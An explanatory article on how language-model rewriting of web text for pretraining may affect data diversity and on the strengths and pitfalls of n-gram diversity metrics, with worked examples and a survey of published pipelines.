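# Does rewriting web text with language models cost pretraining data its diversity, and can n-gram metrics tell?

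## What is rewritten pretraining data, and why might it be less varied than the web?

A large language model learns most of its language skills and facts during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a training set of billions or trillions of tokens. Most of that text comes from the public web. Since 2024, developers have increasingly added rewritten text, which is web text that another language model has restated in a different form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Rewritten text is usually cleaner than the original page, but it may also be more uniform, because one model restates pages that many people wrote in many different ways.

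### How a web corpus is made

Most open web corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) starts from everything the archive had collected before 2023, about 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens, and describes each step in turning it into a training set. Much of the later work on rewriting starts from the paper's benchmark and dataset, both called DCLM.

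Web data starts as HTML, so software first extracts the readable text from each page. Simple rules then remove spam and pages that are too short or too repetitive. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centered model, reports that rules written for Arabic removed 25 to 44 percent of the documents in crawls from 2014 to 2017 and about 14 percent in crawls from 2023 and 2024. The next step removes duplicates, since the same article or boilerplate paragraph appears on many sites.

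In the last step, Li and colleagues used a small quality classifier that scores a document from its bigrams, or pairs of consecutive words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and half were positive examples drawn from a collection of instructions with model answers and from high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. After trying thresholds of 15 and 20 percent, they kept the top-scoring 10 percent of what the earlier steps had left, which came to 3.8 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 percent of the original pool.

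"Quality" in such a pipeline means likeness to the positive examples, and a page can score badly for reasons that have little to do with its facts. For *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex retrieved web pages that helped answer factual test questions, then searched for those pages in its own corpus. The final corpus contained 35 percent of them, the pipeline had never collected another 41 percent, and filters had removed the remaining 24 percent. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), which describes a model for text and images, argues that standard filters discard exactly the seldom-seen pages where rare facts concentrate. So filtering (choosing which original documents to keep) may also reduce variety, even before a model rewrites anything.

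### Three responses when good text runs short

Filtering this hard leaves less text than a large training run needs. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Nemotron-CC*, which describes a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, that only about 1 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens are distinct and the rest are near-duplicates that the original cleaning missed. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens. A run of that length on DCLM alone would repeat each distinct passage about fifteen times. Text runs out much sooner in smaller languages. In *Jais 3*, natural Arabic web text and literature make up 19 percent of the main training stage, and translated and synthetic Arabic is the largest group because there is far too little natural text to fill the token budget.

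A developer in this position can loosen the filter, repeat the text that passed it, or have a model rewrite documents. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares these options. Its smallest experiment starts with a pool of 72 billion tokens and trains a model of about 1 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens.

- **Repeat.** Keeping the top 10 percent leaves 7.2 billion tokens, so the model reads each of them four times. Nguyen and colleagues set four as the limit in their main experiments because earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues had found diminishing returns beyond it.
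- **Loosen.** Keeping the top 20 percent gives 14.4 billion tokens and only two passes, but the added pages have lower scores.
- **Rewrite.** Nguyen and colleagues had a model restate the whole pool, kept the best-scoring 10 percent of the rewrites, and added those 7.2 billion tokens to the 7.2 billion of top-scoring originals. The model again makes two passes, and half of what it reads is now rewritten.

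Developers can combine these. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues loosened the filter before they rewrote anything. They scored each page with three classifiers and used the highest score. They also switched off the rule-based filters for high-scoring pages, because they had found that those rules removed 18 percent of the tokens that a quality classifier rated highly.

### One page, rewritten twice

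*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) prints several of its rewrites next to the source text. One source is a shop page for an intercooler, a part that cools the compressed air going into a turbocharged engine. The text is typical of a web crawl. The product title appears three times, mixed with the navigation words "Home" and "More Views". According to a short sales paragraph, the B&B intercooler has 100 percent more cooling area than the stock unit (the part the car came with) and 35 percent more than any other aftermarket cooler, so the engine gets cooler air, detonation is less likely and boost pressure can go up. The intercooler "Bolts in stock location with minor modifications" and comes in silver aluminum or black powder coat, with a note to allow two weeks. The heading "APPLICATIONS" is followed by the car model, the Porsche 911 (930),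 and all twelve model years from 1978 to 1989, listed individually.

The rewriter was an open Mistral language model with 7 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues inserted each page into a fixed prompt to have the model rewrite the page either as a full article in the English of Wikipedia, "regardless of its original content or formatting", or as a list of question-and-answer pairs covering all the information in the document. The model drew each token at random from the likeliest candidates. A temperature of 0.7 favored likelier tokens, and a top-p of 0.95 excluded the least likely ones, which together hold roughly 5 percent of the probability. A light filter then dropped outputs that were far too short or far too long.

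The encyclopedia version is three paragraphs long. It keeps both percentages, the two finishes, the two-week wait and the chain of benefits to the engine, much of it in the shop's own words. It drops the leftover navigation text, as intended, but also loses the clipped phrasing of a parts catalog. The model expanded "Bolts in stock location" into a full sentence about a product "designed to bolt into the stock location", changed the "minor" modifications to "minimal", and replaced the twelve years with a range. It also added things the shop never wrote. Its article opens with "a high-performance cooling system" and closes by recommending the part as "an ideal choice" for owners who want more performance.

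The question-and-answer version has nine pairs. It stays closer to the shop's wording and keeps all twelve years, but it gets a central fact wrong. The answer to a question about the stock unit's cooling area is "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", which credits the page's main selling point to the stock unit instead of the product on sale. Another pair misreads the verb in "Bolts in stock location" as a noun, and its question is about where to install the bolts.

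One page can't show how often rewrites contain errors, but researchers have measured the average length of many rewrites. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, against 1,243 for the DCLM originals. A cap of 1,024 tokens on each rewrite probably explains part of the gap. Some of the missing text must be clutter like "More Views", and the rest is detail that was in the originals.

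### Rewriting and generation from scratch

The answers above are supposed to take their facts from the shop's page, however badly they turn out. In generation from scratch, a model writes training text from a topic or an outline, with no source document to restate. Kang and colleagues also made a corpus this way. Their model drafted an outline for a ten-chapter textbook from the themes of a web page, then wrote each chapter, about 450 tokens long, from the outline. One outline is about the spring training of the Baltimore Orioles baseball team and includes a chapter on injuries. The prompt for writing the chapters no longer contained the web page, so any detail missing from the outline had to come from the model's parameters.

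*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI Team, 2025) calls writing text from scratch "generator-driven" and rewriting existing text "source rephrasing". (Many papers say "rephrasing" for rewriting and "generator" for the rewriter.) DatologyAI sells data curation, including rewriting, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the reasoning is easy to check. A model writing from scratch can use only the knowledge it has stored, with its gaps and errors, and a model that has stored enough is large and expensive to run. A rewriter only has to restate the text it is given, so a small model can do the job and the topics come from the web.

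The line between the two is blurry in practice, because prompts differ in how much they let the model add. Su and colleagues wanted a rewriter that changes the style of a text without serving as a "knowledge bank". Nguyen and colleagues used a freer prompt, which has the model reason about the purpose of a page and then write an improved version using both the page and its own knowledge.

### From WRAP to trillions of tokens

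Generating pretraining text from scratch came before rewriting web text. Well-known examples are TinyStories, a set of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote in 2023, and the textbook-style text behind Microsoft's early Phi models. Rewriting the web for pretraining became popular with WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), which Maini, Seto and colleagues proposed in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). They had a 7-billion-parameter model restate passages from a web corpus in four styles: language a toddler could follow, Wikipedia-like English, terse and abstruse prose, and questions and answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model often lost information when rephrasing longer ones.

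Maini and colleagues also argued that rewriting real pages keeps the web's natural diversity of information but removes its noise, and developers still rely on this argument. A model that has seen no typos or broken sentences may fail on the messy text that users type, so the team mixed rewritten and original text one to one. In later work, developers tuned the mixing ratio, which is the share of rewritten tokens in the mixture.

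By the end of 2024, rewriting had produced 1.9 trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC. Su and colleagues rewrote low-scoring pages once, in the style of Wikipedia, to remove errors and redundancy. They rewrote high-scoring pages with five prompts, which turned 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion. In 2025 the DatologyAI Team named Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers had reported substantial use of rewriting or gains from it.

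The volume of rewritten data has kept growing. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) at Hugging Face generated more than a trillion tokens to compare prompts, rewriters and source texts. Some of their prompts recast a page as a math problem, a table, an FAQ or a tutorial. This work led to FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens rewritten by a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. DatologyAI produced about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text for the Trinity models, or over 8 trillion synthetic tokens counting code and other material, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). The largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix.

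One developer's rewrites can also end up in another developer's training data. About 70 percent of the 12.5-trillion-token corpus in *Motif 3* (2026) comes from NVIDIA's public releases, which include successors to Nemotron-CC. NVIDIA's choice of prompts and rewriters may therefore shape models it did not train.

### Why the result might be less varied

Web text includes facts that only a few pages record, phrasings specific to one trade or region, and formats ranging from forum arguments to parts lists. A rewriting pipeline passes all of this through one model, often with one prompt. The model tends to reuse certain wordings, the prompt imposes the same form on every page, and the sampling settings exclude the least likely words, which unusual phrasing tends to use. If the encyclopedia prompt were applied to a million shop pages, the resulting articles might all open with a product name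 followed by "is a" and close with a recommendation, and odd phrases like "Bolts in stock location" might disappear. If later models then learn from such text and write the next round of it, the losses could compound, which is the fear behind the term "model collapse".

Some developers already try to prevent this loss of variety. *Youtu-VL 2.0* rewrote 500 billion tokens of pages that had failed the quality filter, drawing a persona at random for each rewrite so that the output would not all be in one register. One option was style-free, to keep some plain prose in the mix. Su and colleagues dealt with a smaller source of repetition by removing stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:" from their rewriter's output.

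Rewriting can also add variety, depending largely on the alternative. A page and three rewrites of it are more varied than the same page repeated four times, but the rewrites would probably be less varied than three new pages by three other people. Yandex's developers rewrite pages to present the same knowledge in different forms. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives the example of Peter I founding Saint Petersburg in 1703, a fact that is rewritten as a riverboat guide's remark to tourists, a passage in the style of an old chronicle, and a question about the century of the founding.

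The Saint Petersburg passages have the same content but different wording, and "diversity" can refer to variety in either. Lexical diversity is variety of wording, which researchers measure by counting n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens or words. Semantic diversity is variety of content or topic, usually measured with topic labels or text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together. Rewriting one fact in many styles raises lexical diversity and leaves semantic diversity about the same. Rewriting a million different shop pages with one prompt could keep every product but make the wording more uniform.

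Neither n-gram counts nor embeddings measure factual accuracy. The garbled answer about the stock intercooler uses the shop's words and stays on its topic, so both would probably show almost no change.

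## How do n-gram metrics measure the diversity of a corpus?

The n-grams in a text overlap. The shop's phrase "Bolts in stock location" has four words, three bigrams ("Bolts in", "in stock" and "stock location") and two trigrams, which are runs of three words. A text of N words contains N − n + 1 n-grams, because a run can start at any word except the last n − 1. To measure lexical diversity, a program slides a window of n words along the text, counts how often each n-gram occurs, and reduces the counts to a single number.

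The simplest such number is the unique n-gram count, U, which is how many different n-grams the text contains. Dividing it by the total number of n-gram occurrences, T, gives the unique n-gram ratio:

R = U / T

The ratio is 1 if no n-gram occurs twice, and it approaches 0 if a text keeps repeating the same few. (For single words, linguists call it the type-token ratio.) N-gram entropy also takes account of how often each n-gram occurs:

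H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is one n-gram's share of all occurrences, and the sum runs over all the different n-grams. The quantity −log₂ p is larger for rarer n-grams, so H is the average rarity of the n-grams in the text, in bits. For a given number of different n-grams, H is highest when they all occur equally often.

### Where the measures come from

The ratio and the entropy became standard in research on generated text because early neural chatbots gave dull replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained networks to reply to tweets and to lines of film dialogue, and the networks kept giving safe answers. With the film dialogue, four strings such as "I don't know what you are talking about" made up 32 percent of the replies. The team counted the distinct words and distinct bigrams in the replies and divided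 each count by the number of words generated, so that a model could not score higher just by writing longer replies. They called these measures distinct-1 and distinct-2. On the film dialogue, distinct-2 was 0.0136 for the standard method and 0.066 for one that penalized replies likely to follow any message.

Dividing bigrams by words lowers the scores of short texts. A four-word reply has only three bigrams, so its distinct-2 can't exceed 0.75 even if nothing repeats. Later work mostly divides by the number of n-grams, as in the formula above. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines "Distinct-n" this way and uses 5-grams to score data for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower task). *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026) still uses distinct-2, to compare nine prompts for generating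 car-search queries.

Entropy was introduced to correct a flaw in the ratio. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* that the ratio ignores how often each n-gram occurs. Suppose a 100-token text contains only two distinct tokens. The ratio is 0.02 whether each occurs 50 times or one occurs 99 times and the other once, although most people would call the even split more diverse. The entropy is 1 bit for the even split and about 0.08 bits for the uneven one.

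The 2018 paper defines its measure, Ent-n, for "a given sentence", but its reported scores must have been computed over all 2,000 test replies together. Sentences in its Reddit data had at most 53 words, so each contained at most 50 four-word sequences and could score at most about 5.6 bits. The paper reports 6.8 for a plain model and 9.6 for human replies. Papers often leave unclear whether they score sentences separately or together, and this choice can change the answer completely.

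### A worked example with eight bigrams

Take three tiny corpora of four sentences each. Every sentence has three words and so two bigrams, which makes eight bigram occurrences per corpus.

| Corpus | Sentences | Bigram counts | Unique count | Ratio | Entropy (bits) | 2^H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | it is fast; they look light; this costs less; we ship today | 1 each, eight times | 8 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
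| Uneven repeats | it is fast; it is fast; it is light; it is cheap | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.75 | about 3.4 |
| Even repeats | it is fast; it is light; this is fast; this is light | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

In the corpus with uneven repeats, "it is" accounts for half of the occurrences and has a rarity of 1 bit. "Is fast" accounts for a quarter and has a rarity of 2 bits. "Is light" and "is cheap" each account for an eighth and have a rarity of 3 bits. Weighting each rarity by its share and adding the results gives an entropy of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. In the corpus with even repeats, every bigram accounts for a quarter of the occurrences, so the entropy is 2 bits.

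Both corpora contain four distinct bigrams among eight, so their unique counts and ratios are the same. Only the entropy differs, and it is lower for the corpus dominated by "it is". That corpus also reads as the more monotonous of the two, because all four of its sentences open the same way and one sentence appears twice.

The last column converts bits into an effective number of n-grams, the number of equally frequent n-grams that would produce the same entropy. Four evenly used bigrams have an effective number of 4. For the unevenly used ones, it is about 3.4, because "is light" and "is cheap" each contribute less than a full bigram. This scale makes small differences in entropy easier to judge. A drop of one bit halves the effective number, and a drop of 0.1 bits reduces it by about 7 percent.

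### What a low value looks like in rewritten text

Imagine three classified ads, each eleven words long:

- Kettle, brushed steel, whistles loudly. Small dent near spout, hence price.
- Grandad's oak stool, wobbles a bit but holds my weight fine.
- Canvas tent sleeps four if nobody snores, pegs missing, collect Sunday.

A careless rewriter, given one prompt for all of them, might return these:

- The steel kettle is a high-quality product designed for the kitchen.
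- The oak stool is a high-quality product designed for the home.
- The canvas tent is a high-quality product designed for the outdoors.

Ignoring case and punctuation, each set has 30 bigram occurrences. The ads never repeat a bigram, so their ratio is 1 and their entropy is 4.9 bits. The rewrites all share six bigrams, including "is a" and "for the", and each sentence adds four of its own. The rewrites therefore have 18 different bigrams, a ratio of 0.6, an entropy just under 4 bits and an effective number of about 15.5, compared with 30 for the ads.

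The template matters more as the corpus grows. Suppose the rewriter applies it to a thousand ads, each with a new product and setting. The rewrites contain 10,000 bigram occurrences but only 4,006 different bigrams, 4,000 from the product names and settings and six from the template. The ratio of different bigrams to occurrences is 0.4. The entropy is about 7.3 bits, which corresponds to an effective number of only about 160, because the six template bigrams make up 60 percent of the text. So a corpus can contain thousands of different bigrams even when a handful of them make up most of the text, and the unique count alone would not show this.

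Stock phrases of this kind do occur. In *MetaSynth*, Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues (2025) generated financial and biomedical text for further training and found that similar prompts produced texts with repetitive sentence structures. Many of the financial texts opened with phrases like "In today's ever-changing financial landscape". Their model generated text from scratch, though, while a rewriting model is given a different page each time, which may reduce the repetition.

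A rewriter could also lower these numbers without any visible template. If it replaced "wobbles", "rocks" and "a bit shaky" with "unstable" everywhere, the rewrites might open in many ways and still contain fewer unique n-grams than the ads. The unique count would show this loss most directly. Entropy would also fall, though probably by less, because rare phrases make up a small share of all occurrences.

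### Choosing n and deciding what counts as a word

The ratio depends heavily on n. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models describe charts and other time series in words, reports the ratio at five sizes of n for one set of model-written captions. Over about 411,000 tokens, it rises from 0.029 for single tokens to 0.129 for bigrams and 0.605 for five-token sequences.

The reason is that the number of possible n-grams multiplies with each added word, while the number of occurrences hardly changes. Single words repeat constantly in any text, however varied. Very long runs almost never repeat unless someone has copied a passage, so their ratio sits near 1 and mostly picks up duplication. Captions revised by people scored higher than the model's at every size in *CaTS-Bench*, but the gap was widest for bigrams, at 80 percent, and narrowed to 38 percent for runs of five. (A ratio also depends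 on the size of the corpus, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size.)

Some papers add up the ratios for several values of n instead of choosing one. *PBBQ* (2025), which describes a test for social bias in Persian, sums the ratios for n from 1 to 4 and calls the result an n-gram diversity score, so its maximum is 4. Riaz and colleagues list a "4-gram diversity" of 1.6 for a sample of Common Crawl. This is presumably a similar sum, because the share of four-word runs that are distinct can't exceed 1.

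Other papers don't specify n. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a filtered web corpus, defines the ratio for a general n and lists values between 0.0002 and 0.0006 for its own data and four public corpora. These values come from 3 to 6 million different n-grams among 8 to 17 billion occurrences. The n-grams seem to be single words, since billions of words of web text would contain far more than 6 million different word pairs.

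They also use words rather than model tokens. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary. The one for the models trained in *CuraWeb* has 131,072 entries, so a count of distinct single tokens could never exceed that number. The number of distinct words has no such limit, because any misspelling, part number or username can add a new one. Tokenizers also differ. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), which describes a collection of mostly legal and government text, gives token entropies in bits for each of its sources and warns that the tokenizer's efficiency affects them.

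Smaller decisions about how to process the text also affect the measurement. If a program keeps capital letters, "Bolts in" and "bolts in" count as different bigrams. If it splits only at spaces, "location" and "location." count as different words. Web text also contains long runs of symbols. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of ten large training corpora, found that a question mark repeated ten times was among the most common 10-grams in C4, a web corpus built by Google researchers, with about 9 million occurrences. Removing such runs before counting would raise a corpus's measured diversity without changing its readable sentences.

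Numbers computed with different choices aren't comparable, though none of these choices is wrong in itself. The choices sometimes differ within a single paper. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) computes entropy on one model's tokens, a distinct-4 ratio on another's, and a third measure of repetition on lowercased words.

### Within each document or over the pooled corpus

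A program can compute a ratio or an entropy for each document and average the results, or it can compute one score from the pooled n-grams of all documents. Both scores fall when a text repeats itself, but only the pooled score falls when documents repeat each other, which is the main worry with rewritten data.

Within-document averages and pooled metrics can differ widely, as the small examples show. Every sentence in the table's three corpora consists of two different bigrams, so the within-document average is the same for all three, a ratio of 1 and an entropy of 1 bit, even for the corpus in which every sentence begins "it is". The classified ads and their rewrites also have equal averages, because each ad and each rewrite has ten different bigrams. The template is detectable only when the bigrams are pooled across documents.

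He and colleagues found the same pattern in real model output. They generated 1,000 documents with each of several systems and computed the entropy of each document in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Two of the systems had the same average entropy, 5.158 nats, but their pooled ratios for runs of four tokens were 0.801 and 0.750, compared with 0.905 for human-written web text. The system with the lower ratio was blocked from repeating any run of four tokens within a document, so nearly all of its repetition must have been between documents.

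Within-document scores are useful for catching a model that gets stuck repeating the same sentence, but they can't show that a million rewrites open the same way. The pooled score is the relevant one for questions about a whole training set, so a paper that reports n-gram entropy without specifying whether it was pooled leaves out the most important detail.

Zhu and colleagues used an intermediate level for a dataset with many questions about each long passage. They pooled the questions on each passage, computed the ratio for that group, and added up the results over all passages. The same grouping would suit a pipeline that rewrites each page several times, as NVIDIA's did with five prompts for its high-scoring pages. Computing the ratio over one page's rewrites would show whether the prompts produce different text.

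N-gram counts for a pooled corpus also depend on how the metric treats the boundaries between documents. Zhu and colleagues and *PBBQ* join all the texts into one long string before counting, which creates false n-grams that cross those boundaries. For example, joining the four sentences "it is fast", "it is light", "this is fast" and "this is light" would add the bigrams "fast it", "light this" and "fast this" and raise the number of occurrences from 8 to 11. The formula in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) avoids this by collecting n-grams inside each sample before merging the collections. Joining adds about one false bigram per document, which is negligible for documents of several hundred tokens but can matter for short texts such as question-and-answer pairs or search queries.

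Training can also add boundaries, because software cuts the text into fixed-length pieces before a model reads it. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) counts n-grams after this cut, so it includes only sequences that a model could have seen within a single piece.

### Counting over billions of documents

A program can keep every n-gram of a small corpus and its count in memory, but for web-scale text the table soon becomes larger than the text. Lemire and Kaser (2006), in *One-Pass, One-Hash n-Gram Statistics Estimation*, give the example of Shakespeare's First Folio, which takes up 4.6 megabytes but contains over 3 million different runs of 15 characters. Storing those runs alone takes about 8.4 megabytes. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes a search index over 5 trillion tokens, reports at least 2 quadrillion different n-grams of all lengths in that text.

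Exact counting is feasible for a single, small n if many machines each count the n-grams in part of the corpus and then merge their tallies. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* uses this method and stores the results in databases. Some teams save memory by dropping rare n-grams. *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025) counted runs of up to six tokens in as much as a trillion tokens of text and ignored runs that occurred fewer than five times, which was acceptable because the goal was to find frequent phrases. A measure of diversity can't ignore rare n-grams, because they make up most of the different n-grams in natural text.

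The usual solution is to sample. *CuraWeb* represents each corpus with 50 million documents. But samples with the same number of documents can contain different amounts of text, since rewrites are often shorter than their sources. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared unique bigram counts twice, once on samples matched by number of documents and once on samples matched by number of tokens.

Samples of billions of tokens are easily large enough to measure the frequencies of common words accurately. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tests this by splitting a sample of each corpus, 8.5 billion tokens for most of them, into two halves and comparing their word frequencies. Any difference between the halves can only be due to chance. The smallest difference between two corpora was 15 times the largest difference between two halves.

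Unique counts are much harder to estimate from a sample. Lemire and Kaser imagine a text with 100,000 n-gram occurrences in which 99 n-grams occur once each and a single n-gram makes up the rest. A random sample of 100 occurrences has a 91 percent chance of containing only the common n-gram, which would suggest that the text has one unique n-gram instead of 100. Natural text is also skewed, though less extremely. So a researcher can compare the unique counts of two samples of the same size, but can't scale up a sample's count in proportion to the size of the whole corpus.

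Hashing lets a program process all the text with limited memory. A hash function turns any n-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same n-gram. *What's In My Big Data?* describes the simplest method, which starts with a long table in which every entry is "false". For each n-gram in the corpus, the program computes the hash and sets the entry with that number to "true". Repeated n-grams don't change the table because their entries are already true, so the number of true entries at the end estimates the unique count.

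The estimate is a lower bound because different n-grams sometimes share a table entry. If the table has as many entries as there are different n-grams, the estimate misses about 37 percent of them on average. The shortfall grows with the number of different n-grams, so a table that is too small makes a diverse corpus look closer to a uniform one.

A table that stores counts instead of true/false entries can be used to find the most frequent n-grams. On one machine with 224 processors, finding them in the 154 billion tokens of C4 took 9 minutes for single words, a little over two hours for pairs, and under nine hours for sequences of ten. The search for sequences of ten cost an estimated $83.

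Lemire and Kaser study a method that needs far less memory because it stores only a small random sample of the distinct n-grams. At first, the program stores every new n-gram it finds. When its storage is full, it discards those whose hashes don't begin with a zero, about half of them, and ignores any such n-grams from then on. Each time the storage fills again, it requires one more leading zero. At the end, it estimates the number of distinct n-grams by doubling the number in storage once for each required zero. If 2,000 remain and 20 zeros are required, the estimate is 2,000 × 2²⁰, or about 2.1 billion.

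The method works where ordinary sampling fails because an n-gram's chance of staying in storage depends only on its hash, not on how often it occurs. With a good enough hash function, storing about 2,500 n-grams puts the estimate within 10 percent of the true count 95 percent of the time. On a large collection of books, with room for about a million n-grams, the error for runs of ten characters was around 0.2 percent.

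The same pass over the text can also estimate entropy, because the program can keep an exact count for every n-gram it stores. It sums the entropy terms for those n-grams and scales the total to the estimated number of different n-grams. But entropy depends heavily on the few most common n-grams, which a small random selection may or may not include. Lemire and Kaser have no guarantee of the estimate's accuracy and expect it to be poor for English text when storage is small. A full count over a large sample is therefore safer for entropy, while hashing is better suited to counting unique n-grams.

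## When do n-gram metrics mislead?

Even an exact n-gram count can mislead, because it depends on the amount and cleanliness of the text as well as on how varied the writing is.

### More text lowers the ratio

As a text grows, new words appear more and more slowly, because the common ones keep coming back. Heaps' law (linguists also call it Herdan's law) describes this slowdown as a power of the text's length:

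U = K · N^β

Here N is the number of words in the text, U is the number of different words, and K and β are constants that a researcher fits to the data. For words, β usually lies between 0.4 and 0.6, according to *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026), which borrows the law to study lists of ingredients. Dividing both sides by N gives the unique ratio:

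R = K · N^(β−1)

Since β is below 1, the ratio falls as the text grows. With K = 10 and β = 0.6, a million words contain about 39,800 unique words, a ratio of 0.040, while ten million contain about 158,000, a ratio of 0.016. The ratio falls by about 60% and the unique count rises fourfold, with no change in the writing. Bigrams and longer n-grams repeat less often than single words, so their exponents are closer to 1 and their ratios fall more slowly.

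Researchers can't simply use the vocabulary-growth formula to correct for corpus size, because a curve fitted to a million words may be far off at a trillion. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) notes that the formula typically holds over a few orders of magnitude and that vocabulary grows even more slowly in very long texts.

The size effect matters for rewritten data because rewrites are usually shorter than their sources. In samples that Nguyen and colleagues measured, high-scoring web documents averaged 1,451 tokens, the team's own rewrites 719, and NVIDIA's question-and-answer texts 67. A million of the web documents would therefore hold almost 22 times as much text as a million of the question-and-answer texts. If both samples followed the same Heaps curve with β = 0.6, the web sample would contain about six times as many different words, but the question-and-answer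 sample would have a ratio of different words to total words more than three times as high. A paper could therefore present either sample as more diverse, depending on which number it reported.

Matching the number of tokens removes this effect but measures something different, so a careful comparison includes both equal numbers of documents and equal numbers of tokens. Rewriting works page by page, so comparing equal numbers of documents measures how it changes the variety of a given pool of pages. Comparing equal numbers of tokens measures how much variety a model sees in a fixed training budget. It also favors short rewrites, because more of them fit in the budget and the extra source pages bring in more topics and names.

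Entropy estimates have the opposite bias and come out too low in small samples. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If someone estimates it from two tosses, the estimate is 0 when the tosses match and 1 when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. N-gram entropy is underestimated too, because a small sample misses most of the rare n-grams. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) calls the bias substantial for undersampled data and lists several corrections. One popular method approximates the bias with a series and subtracts it. In the experiments in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022), the differences between estimators faded as samples grew, but some of those distributions had only 100 possible outcomes, while web text has billions of possible bigrams.

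The problem gets worse with longer n-grams. The entropy of a sample of a million n-grams can't exceed log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. If nearly every 5-gram in the sample occurs only once, the entropy will be close to that limit for any text and will mostly reflect the sample size.

One remedy is to compare corpora at several sizes. *Lexical and Statistical Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature* (2026) did this for two Bangla corpora. Entropy rose with the number of sentences in both, but it was higher in the literary corpus at every size, so sample size didn't explain the difference.

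Document length can also distort within-document scores. He and colleagues compared text generators at equal entropy, because a generator can make its text more predictable by choosing likelier words. Documents from one rival, BD3-LM, averaged 752 tokens, against roughly 960 to 980 for the team's own models, and the shorter length lowered BD3-LM's entropy. On whole documents, BD3-LM had about twice the perplexity (how surprising a text is to another language model) of the team's models at the same entropy. The gap shrank to between 7 and 23 percent when the team scored only the first 512 tokens of each document.

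### Noise raises the score

N-gram metrics count a misspelled word the same way as a rare one. A typo changes every n-gram that includes the word, so one in the middle of a sentence changes two bigrams or five 5-grams. If one word in a hundred has a typo that occurs nowhere else, about 2 percent of all bigram occurrences and about 5 percent of all 5-gram occurrences become one-offs. Serial numbers and broken markup have the same effect, and menus put unrelated words side by side, as in "Home More Views".

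Such noise probably matters more in large samples, where ordinary words add few new strings. A large English dictionary has only several hundred thousand entries, so most of the millions of distinct strings that *CuraWeb* counted in each corpus must be names, numbers, codes, foreign words and errors. The corpus with the largest number of distinct strings had a substantially lower quality score than *CuraWeb*'s own corpus.

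Removing noise from text can lower its n-gram diversity. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a cleaned collection of nearly a million scanned books from Harvard Library, whose text had contained many character-recognition errors. Cleaning lowered the share of distinct bigrams from 46.4 to 38.8 percent and that of distinct trigrams from 74.5 to 69.2 percent. Over the same steps, a score for how efficiently a tokenizer encodes the text rose from 80.4 to 86.6, which suggests fewer garbled words, since these break into many tokens.

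The cleaning also separated indexes and bibliographies, which contain many rare names, from the main text. But an earlier project had already corrected scanning errors in the five most common languages, and in those languages the new pipeline cut the share of distinct bigrams by only about half a point. Most of the larger drop therefore probably came from correcting errors. Judged by an n-gram metric alone, the uncorrected scans would look like better training data.

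Nguyen and colleagues give an extreme example. A spam page repeats search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote" inside meaningless strings of rare words like "sympetalous", "nidifugous" and "imbrangles". Their rewriter turned the page into plain instructions for putting a spreadsheet into the note-taking program OneNote. The instructions keep repeating "Excel spreadsheet" and "Click on", so they would almost certainly have a lower unique ratio than the spam, even though they are the only version from which a model could learn anything useful.

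A weak generator can produce this kind of noise itself. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) had early open models imitate abstracts of medical papers. The imitations' vocabulary grew faster than the originals', mainly because the models produced terms that occurred only once. The excess shrank as the models got larger. A later comparison, *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), found that vocabulary grew much faster in human text than in the output of any model it tested. Both results could be correct, since a poor model may invent words and a competent one may use mostly common words. But the first result means a worse rewriter could look more diverse than a better one.

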